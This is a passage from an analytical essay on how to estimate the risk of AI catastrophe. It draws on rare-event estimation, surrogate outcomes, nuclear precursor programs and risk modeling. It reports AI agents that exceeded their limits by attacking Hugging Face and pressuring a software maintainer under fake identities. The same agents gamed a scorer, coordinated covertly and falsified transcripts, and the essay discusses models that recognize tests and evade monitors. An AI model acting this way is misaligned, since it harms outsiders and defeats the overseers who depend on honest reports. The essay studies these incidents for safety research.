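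They also checked whether GPT-5.4 showed any kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought to track. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none, so they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 29 conversations per million. The rule of three would give a bound of about four per million. Theirs is higher because they assumed that the audit would notice a new behavior only after ten cases, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviors. The conclusion still depends on the audit never missing a behavior that appears ten times. The evidence for this is that the audit would have caught one fairly common behavior, the calculator trick, before the release of an earlier model.

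### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several groups have tried to measure rarer behavior by making it more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for individual requests. It alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from that version, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is about two in a million, which would take millions of samples to measure directly.

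Such corrections become less reliable as events become rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compared estimates from several methods with known probabilities. Some estimates fell to zero, and one method overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events the most.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that estimates the probability of a rare response in stages. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the most extreme responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get 1,000 whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats the process until enough responses pass the chosen threshold. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was set to reason at length, the cutoffs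 rose from 878 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. RARETRAP needed 3,700 responses to estimate that about one prompt in 3,000 produces 20,000 tokens or more. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained only one or two such responses.

Eshra and colleagues found that RARETRAP's estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. They studied only excessively long responses and endless repetition. The prompts are random strings of tokens generated with the help of a second model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

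The method also requires a scale of intermediate stages leading to the outcome. A response must reach 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, but nobody knows which mild misbehavior, if any, precedes a catastrophe. If a model behaves perfectly until it has a chance to take control, there are no intermediate stages to measure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that triggers one. Researchers would describe the inputs as a probability distribution, calculate how that distribution changes as it passes through each layer of the model, and use the result to estimate the probability. In the center's example, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the probability is one in 10⁴⁰ when the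 features are independent, which is too low to establish by sampling, but one in 100 when they always occur together. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the calculation captures the connections between features.

This approach could in principle catch a model that recognizes tests. A model that pretends to be safe should sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, perhaps once in a trillion tests. Testers would never see the mistake, but a good enough calculation could show that it was more probable than for an honest model. The center says its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, the kind of weighted sampling described above.

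The calculation also requires a program that can reliably recognize a catastrophic output, which the center does not know how to build. The other methods lack such a program too. Researchers can check forecasts about chemical instructions, false claims or endless repetition because models produce these often enough to count, and the accuracy they have measured applies to those behaviors.

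## Using smaller incidents as a stand-in for the catastrophe

Nobody can check a predictor against an AI catastrophe, so an auditor might instead check it against a smaller harm that does happen, called a stand-in outcome. For example, the auditor might test whether flagged models later hack other companies' computers more often than unflagged ones. If they do, the auditor might conclude that the audit would also identify models capable of causing mass death or a lasting loss of human control. That conclusion holds only if whatever raises or lowers the risk of hacking does the same to the risk of catastrophe, through the same mechanism.

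### The condition for a valid stand-in

Medical researchers have stated this condition exactly. Drug trials often cannot wait for patients to die or become disabled, so researchers measure an earlier sign, called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Writing T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment a patient received, the main requirement is:

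Risk of T, given S and Z = Risk of T, given S

Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help predict the true outcome. The surrogate must also predict the true outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the true outcome.

Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Two patients with the same blood pressure then have the same risk of stroke, whether or not they take the drug, so blood pressure is a valid surrogate for stroke. A second drug lowers blood pressure equally well but also makes bleeding in the brain more likely. A trial of the second drug that measured only blood pressure would show a benefit even if the drug caused more strokes than it prevented.

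The same logic applies to a predictor if its result takes the place of the treatment. Let a be the chance of catastrophe from a model that has had no smaller incident, and b the chance from a model that has had one. If Prentice's requirement holds, then for any group of models:

Chance of catastrophe = a + (b − a) × chance of an incident

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 for a model that has no incident (a) and 1 in 100 for a model that has one (b), whether or not the model was flagged. If flagged models have a 40% chance of an incident and unflagged ones have a 10% chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.41% for a flagged model and 0.11% for an unflagged one. Nobody knows a or b, but flagged models are more dangerous as long as b is larger than a and both are the same for flagged and unflagged models. If a and b differ between the two groups, the unflagged models could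 be more dangerous even though the flagged ones have more recorded incidents. This could happen if an audit flags careless models that break rules openly and passes careful ones that hide what they do.

Checking the requirement takes data on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, tested whether relapses in the first year of treatment could stand in for lasting disability at two years. One of its four conditions for a valid surrogate is that the treatment significantly improves the true outcome. The researchers could check this because some patients became disabled.

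Even with such data, the standard is hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The check is even harder when outcomes are rare. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* had to adapt the criteria for highly effective vaccines because few vaccinated people get the disease. There have been no cases of AI catastrophe, so the argument for using a smaller harm as a stand-in has to rest on knowing how it would lead to the larger one.

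### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that knowledge about reactors. In its precursor program, the NRC scores incidents by how close they came to damaging a reactor's core. In 1978 an independent review of reactor risk recommended studying such events, and the NRC set up the program after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Federal rules require plant operators to report certain events. Analysts discard about 85% of the reports in a first screening and analyze the rest using a risk model of the plant. For example, if a plant lost outside power while an emergency generator was under repair, they would enter both facts into the model and calculate the chance that the remaining equipment and the operators would also fail. An event usually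 counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score among the events since 1973, at 0.4. It started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event the NRC scores at 0.001. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and part of the core melted. This shows that a near miss can resemble the accident that follows. But the NRC calculated the 1977 score after the accident, so the score isn't evidence that the program predicted it.

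The scores of the significant precursors since 1973 add up to about 1.0, meaning they would produce about one core-damage accident on average. One did occur, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list of precursors because it was an actual accident. The match is reassuring, but a single accident cannot confirm the scale, and two events from the 1970s account for about 70% of the total score.

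Serious near misses have become rare by the NRC's count, with the latest significant precursor dating from 2002. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identifies 74 precursors over the decade, including ten in 2024, when there were 165 event reports. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so a simple count of incidents would have been a poor measure of the danger.

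The method works because engineers know how a smaller incident can lead to an accident. Fuel overheats when a plant cannot remove its heat, and engineers know which pumps, valves and generators are needed to remove it. They can also estimate how often each part fails, because parts fail in routine tests far more often than cores melt. A fault that stops a generator in a monthly test would also stop it in an emergency, where it could contribute to a meltdown.

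However, a model cannot score a route to an accident that it leaves out. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in 2017. In 2024, most of the models still did not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to assess those separately, even though the highest-scoring near miss, Browns Ferry, was a fire of this kind.

### From ordinary violence to stranger homicide

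In violence research, the link between smaller incidents and the catastrophe is much less clear. Hospitals can validate a risk scale on thousands of assaults, but the public most fears the killing of a stranger by someone with psychosis. A 2009 review by Nielssen and colleagues put the rate of such killings at about one per 14 million population a year. Finland's rate is about three times as high, at one per 4.5 million, according to figures in *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals* (Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues, 2026).

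Drug and alcohol problems and personality disorders raise the risk of both ordinary violence and homicide. It is less clear that they raise the risk of killing a stranger. Nielssen and colleagues found few features that distinguished people who had done so. A violence scale might therefore flag these offenders as often as it flags other violent patients, but it could not separate them from the far larger number who will never kill a stranger.

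Even a scale that carried over perfectly would be of little use. About 3% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point, so one killing a year per 14 million people means roughly one for every 420,000 people with a history of psychosis. If flagged people were twice as likely to kill, a health service would have to detain about 210,000 of them for a year to prevent one killing.

Stranger homicide also doesn't seem to be simply the far end of a scale of violence. Räsänen and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering 1,438 offenders with psychosis and estimated that about 13% of their homicides had stranger victims. They suggest that symptoms such as delusions affect how likely someone is to be violent more than whom they attack, and that victims are often family members because family members are closest. In one Finnish study they cite, exceptionally violent killings had stranger victims less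 often than other killings did (2.7% versus 9.4%).

The offenders also differ from one another. *Crime-scene and offender characteristics in conventional and nonconventional stranger homicides* studied men in Sweden who had killed strangers. Among the killings it classed as unconventional, 77% of offenders whose behavior had seemed disturbed had a severe mental disorder, compared with 18% of the rest. A predictor that worked for one of these groups might fail for the other.

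Stranger homicides are too rare for researchers to settle the question by testing a scale on them directly. Finland recorded 40 by people with psychosis between 1980 and 2014. At that rate, it would take nearly 90 years to collect the 100 outcomes that Beaudry and colleagues' guideline requires for a validation study.

### The incidents of July 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents working on hacking exercises took unauthorized action against outsiders. The incidents gave AI researchers real harmful conduct to study, although neither was close to a catastrophe.

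The larger incident was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating it and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to trick the program they believed would score their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and their reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task.

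The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some safeguards were turned off. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting harm.

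AISI staff reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, so we know what share of runs each count represents. The last column below gives the range of true rates compatible with each count if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized action | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

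One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the true ranges are wider. The problem is far worse for Hugging Face, where the agents recruited each other. The 700 attackers shared a message board, so they are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones.

The rates also depend heavily on the starting point. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript of the attack. Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Like a nuclear precursor score, this rate measures the chance of the next step given how far things have already gone. But the next step here was an attack on a software project, and nobody has measured the chance of going from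 there to a catastrophe.

### What anyone had predicted

AISI's account of its incident includes no probability estimate made beforehand. However, its staff made an informal prediction when they left out any instruction not to deceive outsiders. They explain that it had not been clear that models with safety training needed one. They had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI later wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the agents' actions.

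Three months earlier, AISI researchers had published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), which tested models' alignment in scenarios that none of them could reliably tell from real use. The scenarios varied factors such as the model's freedom to act and whether it faced replacement. The paper lists the limited range of scenarios as a weakness. This limitation mattered in July, when the trouble arose in a routine test of hacking ability.

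OpenAI had smaller warnings before the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May. They add that, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access on June 26 to the software store that later hosted the main board. A precursor program might have scored both events. In hindsight they look like steps towards the attack, but a message board's value as a predictor is unknown, because nobody has published how many other training runs had similar boards that no attack followed.

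### What the incidents can validate

The incidents are more useful for testing how well a method predicts conduct of the same kind. One method is to ask a model about an action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model's answers about harm were therefore a poor guide to its actions, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had argued about questionnaires in general.

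In the original incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people involved were not real when they were, and its justifications were invalid. This also bears on a common reason for dismissing staged tests, which is that a model that misbehaves towards people it describes as simulated might still behave well towards real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehavior in simulations as important evidence even when the model's stated belief is that it is in one. They found similar results in models from other companies. These findings support staged tests as predictors of real attacks, though only for a kind of attack that researchers recreated after seeing it.

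AISI's security monitoring can be checked too. It raised an alarm over unusual traffic from one testing system three days after the unauthorized actions began. A review of all the runs later found ten with such actions. If the alarm covered only one run, the monitoring had caught about a tenth of them. AISI had not built it to watch the agents, so this figure is weak evidence about purpose-built monitors. Still, a developer needs a complete review of this kind to measure a monitor's sensitivity.

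### What they leave open

None of this shows that a method that predicts unauthorized hacking would also predict a catastrophe. The best argument that it would is that the July agents did several things a lasting loss of human control would probably require. They ignored limits they understood, worked together without permission and tried to hide evidence. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied made the record show a different command from the one they ran.

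The agents' aims are a reason to doubt that these incidents can stand in for a catastrophe. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tampered with transcripts to fool an automated scorer, not people. The attack arose from impossible tasks, which developers can remove. An agent that will do anything to pass a test may not seek power once the test is over, or it may seek power whenever that helps it pass.

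To judge between these possibilities, investigators would need to know whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training produced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should answer both questions. Both were outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation, as was the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

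The response to an incident can also make later incidents a poor stand-in for the catastrophe. AISI (2026) reports extensive work on its security, test environments and monitoring since July. These measures should reduce incidents by removing opportunities, whatever the models are inclined to do. Next year's models could therefore attack outsiders half as often in AISI's tests without any change in the risk of catastrophe elsewhere. In Prentice's terms, the treatment would have affected the surrogate without affecting the true outcome by the same route.

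The risk of catastrophe can also change when the rate of small incidents does not. *SPIRIT-Surrogate* describes a later approach to surrogates, which requires that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. A model that behaved well until it had a real chance to take control would violate this requirement, because training could make it much more or less dangerous without changing its record of small incidents.

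### Whether incident databases support a rate

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents in public databases. Dividing the number of entries by the number of years gives a rate of published reports. Converting that into a rate of incidents requires knowing how much AI use the reports cover, what share of incidents anyone noticed, and what share of those became public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate trends because it knows how many reactors are running, the law specifies what operators must report, and analysts apply the same criteria to every report.

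AI companies have no common standard of this kind. The Indian Express names five that disclosed, within a few months, unwanted behavior by agents: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI. A company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to disclose, so a longer list of incidents may reflect a better search.

Research on repeat homicide shows how much selective reporting can distort a rate. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of homicide recidivism and Schizophrenia*, Golenkov, Nielssen and Large (2014) found three published reports in which 21 of 264 homicide offenders with schizophrenia (8%) had killed before. They then asked researchers whose published studies hadn't mentioned earlier homicides. In those researchers' 11 samples, the figure was 2 of 537 (0.4%). Part of the gap may be real or due to poor memory, but an estimate based only on the published reports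 would have been about 20 times the rate in the other samples. With AI, the bias could run in either direction, because dramatic incidents attract attention but companies have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing ones.

A database can still show that a kind of incident is possible, and it gives a minimum count. A company has to search a defined set of records to estimate a rate. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during hacking tests, although it had been told that it had no access. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

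Four in 9.2 million is still not a useful rate, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, whose setup had mistakenly connected the model to the internet. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with that fault. The search's sensitivity is also uncertain. A search that detected only 47% of serious incidents would still have had a 5% chance of finding all four known ones.

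## Building an estimate from steps that can be checked separately

A small incident can be good evidence about one step towards a catastrophe, even though it is weak evidence about the whole. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses such evidence to estimate the risk of disasters, including ones that have never happened. Analysts split a disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is from the best evidence available, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole.

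The table splits up one catastrophe, a pandemic that kills millions and that someone started with an AI model's help. The estimates are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try in a year | 10 | Police and intelligence records |
| Share of them who get useful help from an AI model | 1 in 5 | Tests of models' knowledge and safeguards |
| Share of those who complete the laboratory work | 1 in 20 | Trials in which volunteers do harmless versions of the work |
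| Share of those who release what they made | 1 in 10 | The few known attempts at such attacks |
| Share of releases that kill millions | 1 in 10 | Records and models of past epidemics |

Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.001 pandemics a year, or one every 1,000 years. Each share applies only to people who got through the steps before it. If the third row covered everyone who tries, rather than only those who had useful help, the product would be wrong.

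### Trees and networks

The table follows one path through an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches wherever things could go differently. A fault tree starts from the disaster instead. Analysts ask what would have to happen for it to occur, then what would have to happen for each of those things, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. Where several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. Where any one of several would be enough, they work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from one. If an attacker has a 2% chance of stealing a pathogen and a 1% chance of making it, the chance of succeeding by at least one route is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or just under 3%.

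Both calculations go wrong if the events share a cause, as they do when safeguards fail together. A Bayesian network can represent shared causes. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the values of the variables that point to it. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at biology. An attacker using it has a 30% chance of passing each of two steps if the model is strong and 2% if it is weak. Each step then has a 16% chance overall, and simple multiplication gives 2.6% for passing both. The network gives 4.5%, because a strong model helps with both steps. If analysts then learn that someone has passed the first step, they can update the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 94%, which raises the chance of passing the second step from 16% to 28%.

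### The Reactor Safety Study

The US government first applied fault trees and event trees on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and government official Saul Levine led the three-year, $3 million project. Their difficulty was much like the one with AI. They had to think of all the important ways a reactor could melt down when no such accident had happened, as agency historian Thomas Wellock explains in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. They estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

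Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and were sure only that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. Its faults included a poor treatment of failures with a common cause, which made reactors look too safe, and giving no credit for operators' ability to adapt during an accident, which made them look too dangerous. Lewis and colleagues added that nobody can prove a fault tree includes every route to an accident. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring it.

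In January 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the agency no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs. Small coolant leaks and operator error both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island two months later, and according to Wellock the study had named both as significant contributors to the risk. The study had identified an important route to a meltdown, but a single accident couldn't show whether its probability for that route was right.

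Later experience suggests the study's probability was too low. Rose and Sweeting (2016) analyzed past core-melt accidents worldwide and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times the study's rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that assessments of individual plants give probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, in many cases even lower than the 1975 study's figure. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method badly underestimates the risk.

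This test is imperfect because there have been only a handful of meltdowns, and the worldwide record includes reactors such as Chernobyl's, a type the American study did not cover. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had also defended the study. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. Still, a fivefold or larger discrepancy is a warning for AI, because reactor engineers had far better data on pumps and valves than anyone has on the steps to an AI catastrophe.

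### Three adaptations to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) has assessors put the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions at each step. It avoids precise probabilities because nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also find its own way around a barrier.

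Assessors look for routes to harm that others have missed by working through a list of a system's abilities, its areas of knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". As a result, their estimates fall in bands too wide to show whether a new safeguard has halved a risk.

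SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, models fewer scenarios in more detail. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack could be combined in 560 ways, so they keep only a representative few. For each, they estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how increasingly capable AI models would change it.

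A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, defines those levels of ability. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest that its AI model could solve. Experts give a best guess and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random from the ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

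Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a planted error is probably easier to notice than one the whole field shares.

Two of the method's simplifications matter a great deal for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues assign zero probability to any route outside the model. Their ranges also describe uncertainty about averages, so the ranges probably underestimate the total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

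The third approach uses Bayesian networks to judge when the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks becomes intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) favors these networks because they can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. One way to combine expert opinion with data is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts an attack's success rate at 10%, with confidence worth 20 cases, the estimate counts as two successes in 20. If records then show five successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is seven in 50, or 14%.

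Jackson and colleagues argue that a Bayesian network doesn't need a history of catastrophes to model one. The calculation can be done without that history, but where there are no records to add, the result follows only from what the experts believed. They suggest adapting seven tests of validity, which would check, among other things, whether the network matches the known stages of an attack, whether experts find it plausible, whether it leaves out important variables and whether it predicts new incidents. Of these, only the last compares the network with outcomes, and the outcomes would be ordinary cyberattacks.

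### How errors combine

All three approaches depend on how errors in the separate steps add up. Suppose each of the five estimates in the pandemic example could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of steps:

3^√5 ≈ 12

If the errors all go in the same direction, nothing cancels:

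3⁵ = 243

The central estimate was one pandemic every 1,000 years. The range is one every 12,000 years to one every 86 years if the errors are independent, and widens to one every 243,000 years to one every four years if they are fully correlated. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 makes the total uncertain by a factor of about 70.

Correlation between the errors also changes the average rate, which matters when deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low. The central estimate is one pandemic every 1,000 years whether or not the errors are correlated, but the average rate is about one every 160 years if they are independent and one every 12 years if they are perfectly correlated.

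Errors in the estimates for different steps are likely to be correlated, because an analyst who underestimates how much AI helps with one step will probably underestimate it for others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that in cyberattacks, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. It says that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. This criticism comes partly from people behind all three approaches, who helped to write the paper.

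Estimating the correlations is hard because there are so many. Five quantities have ten pairs and ten quantities have 45, which is an argument for using fewer steps. Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the values in each run of the simulation from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together but does not correct a mistake that all the experts make.

Using fewer steps also has disadvantages, because experts find narrow questions easier to answer and a detailed model shows where a precaution would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that detailed steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single broad estimate. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen.

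### Validation without outcomes

The central dilemma in the workshop paper is that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but these models are meant to prevent those outcomes. The participants did not resolve this dilemma, but they suggested some partial checks.

One of them is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change one estimate at a time and see how much the total moves. Suppose one route contributes 100 units of risk and another contributes 1. Tripling the second raises the total only from 101 to 103, so there is little point in refining it, unless that estimate is far less accurate than analysts think. If it is too low by a factor of 1,000, the true total is 1,100. In a single chain like the pandemic example, tripling any step triples the total, so the analysis only identifies the step with the widest range.

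A second check is whether rankings stay stable. Analysts can see whether the same variables come out as most important when different experts supply the numbers, and they can compare several models. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same one of three precautions as the most effective at reducing it, which may be enough to choose a precaution. The NRC took a similar view in 1979, when it rejected the Reactor Safety Study's total risk estimate but let staff use its comparisons.

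A stable ranking can still be wrong if every model leaves out the same thing. The Reactor Safety Study concluded that fires contributed almost nothing to the risk, despite the near miss at Browns Ferry, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced.

Workshop participants also warned that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because each covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. A company needs to show that a model's risk is low enough before releasing it, and a lower bound can only show that the risk is too high. The estimates may not even be lower bounds, because they could also overestimate the scenarios they include, and nobody knows whether that error is larger than the one from leaving scenarios out.

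### A trial that checks one step

The workshop paper's most concrete suggestion is partial validation, which means testing one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole model. Randomized trials can do this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

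This result is relevant to the third row of the pandemic example, the share of people with AI help who complete the laboratory work. An analyst who assumed that AI help makes novices many times more likely to succeed should lower that estimate. A smaller effect remains possible. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of unaided novices succeeded (an invented figure), a trial of this size would probably fail to detect a true doubling to 20%.

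The trial does not inform the other four rows: how many people will try, whether a model's safeguards would stop them, whether they would release a pathogen, and how far it would spread. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who might make better use of the same help. Murray and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence applies to particular models and soon becomes obsolete. Developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025.

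How much one checked step helps depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, a perfect answer for one of the five steps reduces the uncertainty of the total only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. If they are strongly correlated, the answer helps far more, because finding that one estimate was three times too high suggests that the others were too. The errors are probably partly correlated. For example, a disappointing laboratory result is some reason to expect less from AI at other technical steps, but no reason to change an estimate of how diseases spread.

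Such a trial is also a better test if analysts write down their prediction first. The workshop paper recommends comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. Otherwise no fresh data is left for validation.

A lasting loss of human control is harder to break into steps that can be checked. The steps might be that a model has a hidden goal, recognizes a real opportunity, gets past its monitors and then resists every attempt to stop it. Researchers can test in simulations whether models get past monitors, but they have no confirmed case of the hidden goal. Murray and colleagues note that this kind of scenario has no baseline without AI, and the workshop paper says the lack of historical parallels makes it harder to list the routes to such a loss.

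The steps may not be separable either. A model that waited for a real opportunity would act only when it expected all the later steps to succeed, so an estimate based on the failure rates of models that try at every chance would understate the probability of catastrophe.

### Language models as experts

Where a step has no data, analysts usually ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' responses, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz tried giving every role to language models, and told each panel member to act as a different kind of expert.

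To test the panels, Lorenz and Fritz used the published success rates of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. Panels made up of an OpenAI or an Anthropic model were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents. The panels were also well calibrated. When they predicted a given success rate, the real rates were on average within about four percentage points of it.

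Several features of this test do not carry over to a catastrophe:

- **The size of the numbers.** An error of five percentage points hardly matters when the true rate is 40%. For a step with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, it makes the estimate useless.
- **Familiar cases.** When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise. The panels had relied on what they knew about existing AI models, and they would know much less about a future one.
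- **Staying within the data.** On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel saw. A catastrophe lies outside all the data.
- **Human behavior.** A benchmark score doesn't depend on how many people want to attack or how defenders respond.

The panels' ranges were also too narrow to use unadjusted, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated intervals. If the ranges are too narrow at each step in a chain of five, the combined estimate looks much more certain than it is.

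Lorenz and Fritz treat calibration on the benchmarks as a test that any reliable estimator must pass. Failing it would rule a panel out, but passing does not show that the panel is right about things nobody can observe. Their panels also agreed with human experts on most questions about cyber risk and sea-level rise, with the largest gaps on distant forecasts and open-ended counts. The first step of a risk model needs such a count, the number of people who will try.

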